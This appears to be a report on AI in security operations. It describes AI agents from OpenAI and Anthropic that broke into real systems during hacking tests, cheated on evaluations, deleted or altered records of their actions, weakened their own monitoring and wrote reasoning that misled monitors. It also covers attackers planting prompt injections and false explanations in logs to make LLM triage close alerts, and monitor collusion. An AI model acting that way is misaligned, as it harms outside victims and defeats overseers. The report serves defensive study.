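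According to OpenAI's timeline, a security alert triggered a wider investigation on 19 July. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise the models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the hack, which was three days before the alert.

In response to OpenAI's news, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in three incidents during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January.

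| Incident | Began | Company recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents got online | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July | 11 days |
| Claude broke into three organisations | April for the earliest | 24 July | Up to almost four months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | About seven months |

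These delays don't measure how well the companies' best monitors work, because many of those monitors weren't running during these tests. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents reportedly made to a German-language coding site from mid-May. Outside researchers made the edits public in September. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs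 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour that is closer to office work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or access token. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

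The serious incidents all happened in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary work, such as paying invoices, would attack anything. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than 100-fold. The public record is also uneven across companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, all of which came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Other companies may have had similar incidents without publishing them.

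### Persistence and deception

An agent may exceed its limits because it keeps trying to complete a task, without trying to hide anything. It leaves accurate evidence for a monitor to examine, whereas a deceptive agent removes or disguises the evidence. The companies mostly attribute the behavior to persistence.

OpenAI says its agents were trying to cheat on the test and rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly inferred that the scoring also checked how they got the answer.

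Some agents tried to conceal their actions. Shepparton News, citing OpenAI's technical report on the incident, reported that some models deleted or altered records of what they had done. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed further cases of agents weakening the monitoring of their own activity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported that agents using models from both companies acted deceptively in the UK institute's tests.

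In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems believing they were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

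In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questions, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. That is hard to explain as a simple mistake about where it was, though it doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

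Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught them. A different set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An innocent explanation can therefore mislead a monitor even if the agent that wrote it was not trying to deceive anyone, which is a problem for any SOC that judges its agents by their stated reasons.

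Human review of monitor warnings may also have contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that training tasks that rewarded cheating partly caused the behaviour. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer.

### Which abilities attackers have shown

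The table separates what attackers or the companies' own agents have done in real incidents, what researchers have shown in tests, and what is still assumed.

| Ability | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working at high speed | Observed | Full control of a cloud environment in about three hours |
| Making many attempts | Observed | About 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack |
| Changing tools after detection | Observed | Malware rebuilt until security products stopped detecting it |
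| Rehearsing on copies of security products | Observed | Attacks tested in the Chinese-speaking group's laboratory |
| Writing text to manipulate an AI system | Observed | Prompt injection against an AI vendor's testing system |
| Altering records of its own actions | Observed | Some of OpenAI's agents |
| Writing an explanation that misleads a monitor | Shown only in tests | Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident |
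| Retrying against a triage model until it closes the alert | Shown only in tests | Experiments with simulated attackers |
| Rehearsing on a copy of the public model a SOC uses | Assumed | No known case among these incidents |

The last assumption is modest, since attackers already rehearse against security appliances, which are harder to obtain than a public model. But an attacker has little reason to target the triage model unless it is an obstacle, and many organisations have only recently given such models authority to close alerts.

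### More traces, less time

AI attackers often leave a lot of evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions in the Hugging Face attack failed. One Claude model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules check for the types of behaviour seen at Hugging Face.

These extra alerts make triage less likely to miss an attack entirely. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 closed 36% of attack alerts. A model that closed each alert independently at that rate would close all five alerts in only 0.6% of attacks that raised five. The real benefit is smaller, because alerts from one attack often look alike and a model may dismiss them all for the same reason.

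A noisy attack can still be hard to understand. Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of weak signals. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of the failed ones. At OpenAI, the agents made enough noise to crash a service, but the company fixed the service without recognising the larger problem.

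A correct verdict is also less useful when the attacker moves quickly. In the 2021 attack on the Illinois centre, an analyst cut off the compromised server 3 hours and 27 minutes after the first alert. In the ShinyHunters case, that response would have come too late, because the intruder had full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Automated defences can be too slow as well. The public software site removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it.

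A language model that gives a verdict in a minute helps only if a person or an automatic control acts on it promptly. Wrongly closing an alert also does more harm when the attack is fast. If triage closes the first alert and escalates the fifth, an analyst does learn of the attack, but the data may already be gone.

How noisy an attack is depends largely on what the attacker wants. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test and had little reason to be quiet. The Russian group wanted to stay hidden, so it rebuilt its malware until nothing detected it and suppressed WhatsApp read receipts to keep victims from noticing that it was copying their conversations. Known cases probably overrepresent noisy attackers, because quiet ones are harder to find. A SOC that tests its triage only on attacks like the one at Hugging Face will be preparing for attacks that are easier to detect.

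## How attackers influence the records a language model reads

Even a quiet intruder leaves some records and chooses part of what they contain. A language model receives these records as text, so a sentence the attacker typed arrives in the same form as a fact a server measured. How easily an attacker can mislead the model depends largely on whether it bases its verdict on the attacker's text or the server's measurements.

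### Who determines what a record contains

Suppose that the intruder in the accountant's account exports a payroll folder from the company's file-sharing service, which asks users for a reason before a large export. The SIEM then adds what other company systems know about the account and the device. The result might look like this invented record:

| Field | Content | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
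| Stated reason | Year-end audit | The attacker's choice of words |
| Browser name | A common browser | The attacker's choice of words |
| Action | Exported the payroll folder | What the attacker did |
| Size | 1.8 GB | What the attacker did |
| Time | 9:52 | What the attacker did |
| Source address | Singapore | What the attacker did |
| Device on the company's list | No | The company's device inventory |
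| Last use of door badge | Leeds office, 9:31 | The building's badge system |

The attacker chooses both the stated reason and the browser name, since anyone can change the name their browser reports. Changing this text is easy and doesn't affect the theft.

The service accurately records the attacker's action and its size, time and source address. The attacker can change these details only by acting differently, for instance by stealing less, waiting until the evening or connecting through a computer in Leeds.

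The device list and the badge record come from systems the attacker doesn't control. Someone with only the accountant's password can't add a laptop to the company's inventory or move the accountant's badge to Singapore.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) similarly divides the fields in cloud logs into those the cloud provider derives itself and those the client supplies, such as file names. The provider copies the client's text into the log exactly, as it should. Protecting the log from tampering therefore doesn't solve the problem, because an append-only log also preserves any false statements the client supplied.

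Provider-derived fields in these records include facts that the attacker causes, which can mislead even when they are accurate. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, describes an investigation in which officers with a warrant traced an intruder's address to a home in California, where they found a compromised computer and its innocent owner. The address was correct, but the intruder had chosen to connect through that computer.

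The fields in a single email can differ greatly in reliability. Casey notes that anyone can falsify the "From" line. The "Received" lines are more reliable because the mail servers that handle the message add them, unless the sender inserted fake ones at the start.

Some facts are much harder for an attacker to change than others. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), an American non-profit's guide for people who write detection rules, ranks evidence on five levels, from "ephemeral values" at the bottom to behaviour at the core of an attack technique at the top. In the payroll example, the intruder can easily switch to another address but can't steal the folder without copying it.

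The guide also ranks evidence by where in a computer it originates. According to the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers may be able to avoid some records by calling lower-level operating system functions. A record made close to the system's core is harder to avoid than one made by an application.

A field's name doesn't show who controls its value. In a 1995 murder case that Casey recounts, the suspect's alibi depended on when someone had last configured a network device. The device took its time from another computer, which the suspect controlled, so the configuration time was not the independent measurement it appeared to be. Investigators had not collected that computer, so nobody could establish whether the suspect had changed its clock.

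As an intrusion spreads, the attacker can control more of the records the model reads. An intruder who takes full control of a server can forge or delete the log entries stored on it and choose everything it reports from then on. Entries the server had already sent to a central store are still useful as evidence.

When an organisation runs the AI agent itself, the agent chooses the text of its reports and stated plans. The records of its payments and file reads result from its actions. A manager's approval in a separate system is an independent measurement, provided the agent can't write to that system.

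### Instructions, false explanations and missing records

A prompt injection in a security record might tell the model to close the alert. It works if the model mistakes the text for an instruction from the people who deployed it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2026, tested which attacker-written fields make it into a production SIEM and reach the agents that use it.

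AI agents' own logs can carry such text too. The security firm Eye Security found that the AI agent OpenClaw stored text from outsiders word for word in the logs it reads to troubleshoot problems. The developers fixed this before the firm published its findings. In the firm's test, the agent detected the planted text and raised a warning.

A false explanation is an innocent-sounding reason for malicious activity, such as "year-end audit" in the invented record. It contains no instructions to the model and looks like the honest reasons other employees enter.

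A model that repeats an attacker's false explanation can make it more convincing by adding accurate details. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues inserted false explanations of faults into the records of IT systems managed by AI agents. The agents often added correct details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the software in use. An analyst who checked those details would find them correct and might then trust the false explanation too.

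Attackers can also influence a verdict by deleting records, acting in ways that nothing logs, or keeping their activity below the level at which a detector responds. Canale removed one layer of logs at a time from his simulation and found that some layers mattered much more than others. Without the records of what programs do on production servers, one set of detectors caught 28% of attacks, down from 72%. Removing performance metrics and similar data, 14% of the total volume, made no measurable difference.

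Casey ranks digital evidence on a seven-level scale of certainty. A single source without protection against tampering counts as "somewhat uncertain", and a log with missing entries is one level lower, at "highly uncertain". The models in ALERT-BENCH often treated a lack of records as a reason for more certainty, closing alerts after searches that returned nothing.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events that a program sent with those that the log system received to find gaps. A mismatch may mean that someone removed or altered records on the way. The comparison can't reveal an event that the attacker prevented the program from sending.

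Too many records can also hide an attack. In Canale's baseline run, the model received at most 25 events per alert. For six of the 65 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, those events included none of the evidence. Nobody had tried to cause these omissions, but an attacker could make them more common by surrounding an important action with routine ones.

Too many events can also weaken the detectors that run before a model reads anything. Canale's detectors give less weight to a signal the more often its rule fires, which keeps false alarms down. When simulated employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the share of attacks using a new malicious program that were caught fell from 70% to 5%, because new programs were no longer unusual. Ordinary software updates were enough to cause this drop, and an attacker who could trigger the same rule many times would have the same effect.

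One check suggested in the paper on system-level monitoring is whether a single source supplies far more than its share of the records, such as one customer account with 90% of the failures reported for a tool. This won't catch an attacker who spreads the activity over many accounts, but it makes flooding the records harder.

### Why treating fields as data is not enough

A common defence is to mark where each field starts and ends and instruct the model to treat everything inside as data. In principle this prevents prompt injection, because a model that follows the rule treats an instruction in a log only as evidence that someone wrote it there, which honest users rarely have reason to do.

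The rule that a model should treat records as data, not instructions, does not protect against false explanations, because they are data. A model can treat "year-end audit" as an untrusted statement by the person using the account and still accept it as true.

Studies of planted text report very different success rates:

- Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models that debug cloud systems and found that they carried out planted commands in anywhere from 0% to 86.2% of trials.
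- Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report an average success rate of 83.4% on three commercial models, with 8.4% remaining after they combined several defences.
- Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured rates from 0% to 96%, with the highest for incident summaries, and their strongest defence cut the average from 26.6% to 11.8%.
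- Pasquini and colleagues found that agents usually flagged ordinary injected instructions as suspicious but could accept a plausible false explanation.

These rates aren't comparable because the researchers used different models and defined success differently. Some counted commands that an agent carried out, and others counted misleading sentences in a summary. The high rate for summaries matters for SOCs that don't let their model close alerts, because the model can still leave the attack out of the summary that the analyst reads.

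Bayes' rule shows why an unchecked explanation is such weak evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by its frequency in attacks divided by its frequency in harmless activity, as with the escalations in the base-rate example.

Suppose that 80% of harmless payroll exports come with a plausible reason. Attackers can easily write one, so suppose that they always do. A plausible reason then multiplies the odds of an attack by 1/0.8, or 1.25. It makes an attack slightly more likely, so a model would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the export is harmless.

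Now suppose the model looks for the audit in the finance department's calendar, which the accountant's account can't edit. It finds a matching audit for 60% of harmless exports but only 2% of thefts. A match divides the odds of theft by 0.6/0.02, or 30, while the lack of a match multiplies them by 0.98/0.4, or about 2.5. (All these percentages are invented.) The check makes the words "year-end audit" useful as evidence because an attacker can rarely arrange for it to succeed.

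The source of the check has to be outside the attacker's control. If the accountant's account can add calendar entries, the intruder can add a fake audit to the calendar before stealing the folder, and the model will use one false statement to confirm another. A support ticket has the same weakness if anyone with a company login can open one. A useful check establishes who created the ticket, whether it existed before the activity began and whether it covers this action.

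An attacker can sometimes get past even an independent check. One who has read the real calendar can steal the payroll during a genuine audit. But this requires waiting for the right week and taking only what an auditor would need, which is much harder than typing two words.

Requiring the model to cite its evidence doesn't solve this problem either. The two Gemini models in Canale's tests cited only events they had received, but they still closed many attack alerts. Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that investigates activity on decoy files. In ten test scenarios, they could trace every assertion in its reports to something the agent had observed. A report that repeats "year-end audit" would also pass that test, because the words are in the log. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that false information could be especially persuasive in a system whose other statements are well supported.

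The paper proposes limiting the length of client-supplied fields, marking them as data and never using their raw text to link events. Its prototype implements only the last of these measures, grouping events by fields that the provider derives. The attacker's words therefore don't affect the grouping, though they might still affect the report that the model then writes.

Deleting the attacker's text is a more drastic option. Pasquini and colleagues propose a filter that sanitises records for agents managing IT systems, and in their tests it blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' performance. Their approach relies on text from users playing little part in diagnosing faults. Security triage is harder to protect this way because the command an intruder typed or the address a browser requested may be the best evidence of the attack.

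### Letting the attacker try again

Canale tested both kinds of text on the two triage models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4. Both models had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data.

In the first experiment, the simulator added fixed instructions to fields that an attacker can write to, and Canale compared each case with and without them. When the instructions appeared in half of these fields across the simulation, flash-lite received them in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven. Neither model closed a case because of them.

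Canale then put instructions in every writable field of the records each attack produced. With the instructions, flash-lite closed one extra case but kept open three that it had closed without them. Gemini 4 closed none and tended to call the cases with instructions malicious. About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs anyway, so the single closure could easily be noise.

Fixed instructions therefore almost never worked, though the samples are small. Zero closures in 13 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%, and zero in seven with up to about 35%. Pandey and Bhujang found a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never got it to classify an attack as benign, but false claims of authority often did.

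The second experiment used an adaptive attacker. Canale selected 46 simulated attacks whose own events included at least one field that an attacker writes. Another copy of flash-lite wrote text for those fields, saw only the verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. It had eight attempts per case against flash-lite and four against Gemini 4. Canale's budget for the Gemini 4 test ran out after 28 cases.

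| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Cases left for the attacker | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | – |

The texts that worked were false explanations. None of them gave the model an instruction, so telling it to treat every field as data did not protect against them.

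These rates are imprecise because they come from only 27 and 24 cases. The 95% confidence interval for flash-lite runs from 11% to 41% after one attempt and from 37% to 72% after eight. For Gemini 4 it runs from 7% to 36%. The gap between the models after one attempt is not evidence of a real difference, and even the gap after four could be due to chance.

The attacker was also a small model. A stronger one might write better explanations, particularly for the cases that Gemini 4 kept open, but Canale's results don't show how much better.

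The attacks a monitor misses without any deception are just as important. Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 attack cases (41%) before the attacker had written anything, and another 15 over the attacker's eight attempts. A team using a model like that should first reduce its ordinary miss rate. Gemini 4 wrongly closed four cases without deception and four more after false explanations, so deception doubled its misses.

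### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At 22% per attempt, eight attempts against flash-lite would succeed in 86% of cases. At 17%, four attempts against Gemini 4 would succeed in 53%. The attacker did much worse than that:

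| Attempts | Flash-lite, formula | Flash-lite, observed | Gemini 4, formula | Gemini 4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | 53% | 17% |
| 8 | 86% | 56% | – | – |

The shortfall shows that cases differ in difficulty. Some attacks have an obvious innocent explanation, and the model accepts the first one it reads. Others include evidence that no innocent explanation can account for. As the easy attacks get past the model, these harder ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

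Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the Gemini 4 result. After the first round, the attacker made three more attempts at each of the 20 remaining cases, and all 60 attempts failed. If each attempt had a one-in-six chance of success, 60 failures in a row would happen about once in 56,000 experiments. Even if the chance were 7%, the low end of the confidence interval, it would happen less than 2% of the time.

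Retrying helped the attacker more against flash-lite than against the other model. When the first attempt failed, each later attempt succeeded about 7% or 8% of the time. This rate didn't fall between the second attempt and the eighth, so more attempts would probably have succeeded in more cases. A test that gives the attacker a single try would therefore have made the two models look about equally safe.

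The formula also assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that the defenders have a chance *d* of noticing each failed attempt and stopping the attacker. To get another try, the attacker has to fail unnoticed, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). An attacker with unlimited patience then succeeds eventually with probability:

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p*(1 − *p*)²(1 − *d*)² + … = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

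If *p* = 0.22 and defenders notice half of the failures, the chance of eventual success is 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.5 − 0.11), or 36%. If they notice none, it is 100%. The formula probably overstates what the attacker gains from retrying, because it treats every case as equally difficult.

Most attempts in Canale's experiment were conspicuous. They led flash-lite to call the case malicious 85% of the time and Gemini 4 81% of the time. If a SOC stops the attacker after 85% of failures, the formula gives a 25% chance of eventual success, barely more than the 22% for a single attempt.

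In practice, *d* will be lower than the share of attempts that the model flags as malicious. An analyst has to open the escalated alert, recognise the attack and act before the next attempt, and analysts miss some of the real attacks they review. Detecting failed attempts also doesn't stop an attacker who succeeds the first time. To reduce that risk, the SOC has to lower *p*, for example by having the model check explanations against records the attacker can't write.

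### Whether the attacker learns the verdict

Canale's attacker saw every verdict immediately, but a real intruder normally has to infer verdicts from how the company responds. If the company disables the stolen account or isolates the machine, the intruder knows that something in the attack failed. If nothing happens, the model may have closed the alert, the alert may be waiting in a queue, or analysts may be watching the intruder before they act.

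An automatic response gives the attacker faster feedback. In Canale's simulation, attacks were contained after a median of 8.9 minutes when the model could isolate machines by itself, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Faster containment limits the damage, but an attacker with several stolen accounts would also learn within minutes that an explanation had failed, and could try another from the next account.

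The experiment also omitted the evidence that live attempts leave behind. Canale's attacker kept rewriting the text in the same recorded case, so earlier failures disappeared. In a real network, a second attempt adds a second set of records. His detectors combine an existing risk *r* with a new signal of weight *w* as 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), so two signals of 0.5 about the same account produce a risk of 0.75. The risk halves every six hours, so an attacker can wait for it to fade, but waiting makes the attack much slower.

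Attackers could replace some of the missing feedback by rehearsing privately on a rented model, and Canale's numbers allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If rehearsal were a perfect substitute for live attempts, practising eight times would raise an attacker's chance of success against flash-lite on the first live try from 22% to 56%. Under the same assumption, practising four times would not have helped against Gemini 4.

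Rehearsal on a different model is less effective. Canale took the 227 texts that the attacker had written against the two Gemini models and tried them on versions of Qwen3-4B, the small open model he had trained to triage alerts. One version closed 28% of the attacks without added text and between 36% and 40% with it, so the texts still had some effect on a model they weren't written for.

A second version, which had also been through reinforcement learning, closed five of 34 attack cases (15%) with no added text. It closed 11 if the attacker could pick the best borrowed text for each case, but that figure is optimistic for the attacker, who would need to know in advance which text would work. On average, it closed between 13% and 21% of cases when borrowed text was added.

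Even with the right model, the attacker would lack the local information that Canale's models received, such as each person's role, team and usual working hours. An outsider can guess some of this, and an intruder who has read the company's email can guess more. An AI agent that works inside the company may already know most of it.

Gemini 4 does not always give the same verdict on the same alert, so a text that passed every private test could still fail on the attacker's only live attempt.

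## When AI systems monitor other AI systems: shared errors, leniency and collusion

An organisation can have a second model check the alerts that a first model closes, or have a model review what its own AI agents do. If two monitors each miss 40% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of attacks get past both. But language models' mistakes are usually related, so more than 16% get past both.

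### Four explanations for a wrong approval

People often call it "collusion" when one AI system approves another's bad work. Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent sends the payroll folder to an outside address, and a monitoring model approves the transfer. The monitor could have approved it for at least four reasons. An experimenter can try to distinguish them by keeping the transfer the same and changing one other thing at a time.

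| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Both models mistook the address for the payroll provider's | Each model approves the transfer when it sees the bare facts alone |
| Leniency | The monitor judged its own work, or work like its own, more gently | The verdict changes when only the apparent author changes |
| Persuasion | The monitor believed the agent's stated reason, "year-end audit" | The verdict changes when the stated reason disappears, whoever the author is |
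| Coordination | The agent and the monitor acted on an understanding between them | The verdict depends on which agent the monitor is paired with, even if the evidence and apparent author stay the same |

Strictly speaking, a monitor and the system it monitors collude only when they coordinate against whoever relies on the monitor.

Each test needs many runs, because a model can give different verdicts on the same case. Coordination is the hardest to establish. Cutting off the agent's messages would disrupt a secret understanding, but it would also remove any persuasive explanation, so a changed verdict could have either cause. The evidence would be stronger if the monitor approved the transfer from its usual partner but flagged it from another copy of the same agent with the same explanation attached. Neither leniency nor persuasion would easily account for that difference.

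### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose that each of two monitors misses a share *m* of attacks. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the monitors always miss the same attacks. Then:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the chance that both monitors miss an attack if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance due to correlated errors. With *m* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. If the first monitor has missed an attack, the second misses it 70% of the time (0.28/0.4), instead of the 40% expected if errors were independent.

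Subtracting the share of attacks that both monitors miss from *m* gives the share that the first misses but the second catches, (1 − *ρ*)*m*(1 − *m*). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves this share compared with uncorrelated errors, whatever the miss rate. In the example, it falls from 24% to 12% of attacks.

This arithmetic assumes that an alert goes to an analyst if either monitor flags it for escalation, so the analyst also receives false alarms from both. A SOC that escalates only the alerts both monitors flag would have fewer false alarms, but in this example it would miss 52% of attacks, more than a single monitor would miss.

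### The attacks that every approach missed

ALERT-BENCH provides rare data on overlapping errors in alert triage, because five approaches investigated the same 225 attack alerts. Multiplying their five miss rates gives 4.1%, so if the errors were independent, all five approaches would miss the same nine or so alerts. Tsegai and colleagues found that all five missed the same 26. The successes also overlapped, since all five caught the same 32 alerts, compared with about four expected under independence.

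Even so, the five approaches together caught 199 of the 225, or 88%, while the best single approach caught 60%. A team could reach 88% by escalating every alert that at least one approach flagged, but it would also escalate 143 of the 1,022 benign alerts. That is a false-positive rate of 14%, or about 14,000 false alarms in a daily queue of 100,000 alerts.

All five approaches ran on GPT-4.1, and their results show that detection depends a good deal on how the model investigates. When one approach missed an attack, another usually caught it. A sixth workflow, also on GPT-4.1, escalated 23 of the 26 alerts that the first five had all missed, so the model could evidently recognise nearly all of these attacks when it investigated them differently.

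The experiment with one model can't show whether a second model would have made different mistakes. The five designs also weren't fully separate, since Self-Consistency is built from ReAct investigations. Some of the overlap came from the alerts. The WordPress scan produced 94 of the 225 attack alerts but 20 of the 26 that every approach missed. For two of the 26, the log also contained a harmless line that was identical except for the time and process number, so no model could have told them apart from the line alone.

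Tsegai and colleagues did compare two models in a smaller test, running the sixth workflow on 300 alerts with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each model missed four of the 54 attack alerts and raised one false alarm, and their verdicts differed on only two alerts. They therefore shared at least three of their four misses, whereas independent errors would give an average of 0.3 shared misses. Four misses are too few to estimate *ρ* well, but in this test a model from another company added very little.

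The models may have agreed because they followed the same workflow and could search the same records. In a test on another simulated network, the workflow missed one attack. The first role searched for a web address that appeared only once and found only the original alert. The second role was supposed to challenge the first role's conclusion, and the third made the final decision, but both had the same incomplete evidence and agreed. Using a different model in one of the roles might not have helped, because none of them had the relevant record.

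Other models in the comparison behaved very differently. Gemma4 31B, an open model from Google, caught all 54 attacks but also escalated about 31 benign alerts. Adding it to the other two models would have caught every attack they missed, but it would also have produced about one more false alarm for every eight benign alerts.

### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured shared errors on general tasks using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more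 often, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common.

These percentages can't be used as *ρ* in the formula. A triage model has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong about an alert always agree. A SOC instead needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same alert.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that comes closer to this. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they match on 82% of questions by luck. The measure divides any matching beyond luck by the most there could be:

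similarity = (observed matching − matching by luck) / (1 − matching by luck)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. For two models with the same error rate, this number equals *ρ*. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for which wrong answer a model prefers and how strongly. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included only models from different developers.

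In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. With nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99% of the time.

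Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the size of the panel and *ρ* is the average correlation between judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more similar judges could never raise the effective number above 2.6.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Kohli chose a dataset in which 100 people had answered each question and often disagreed, and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority. But the amount of disagreement on each question explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

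Newer models are more accurate, but their errors do not appear to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were 91–93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five small open models averaged only 66% accuracy on the same task, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

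A multiple of 7.7 can still correspond to a low rate of joint errors. By the joint-miss formula, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong in 4.8% of cases. Two judges that are each wrong 34% of the time would both be wrong in 11.6% of cases even if their errors were independent. A SOC should therefore not give up accuracy just to get monitors whose errors are less correlated.

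A mixed pair is a closer call. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the strongest models and those of the small open ones. For monitors with different error rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes:

P(both wrong) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If a strong judge is wrong in 8% of cases, a weak judge is wrong in 34%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.07, both are wrong in about 3.6% of cases. Pairing the strong judge with this much weaker one would leave slightly fewer shared errors than pairing it with another strong one. But if the weak judge also wrongly flagged 34% of benign alerts, it would add as many as 34,000 false alarms a day to a queue of 100,000 alerts.

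Which panel was more accurate depended on the task. On the 400 cases, a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six strong models and five weak ones. On 300 harder cases about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three strong models.

None of these four studies used security alerts, so they don't give a value of *ρ* for triage, though they do make zero implausible. A team could estimate *ρ* for its own pair of monitors by running both on the same known attacks and counting the attacks that both miss.

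### Leniency towards a model's own work

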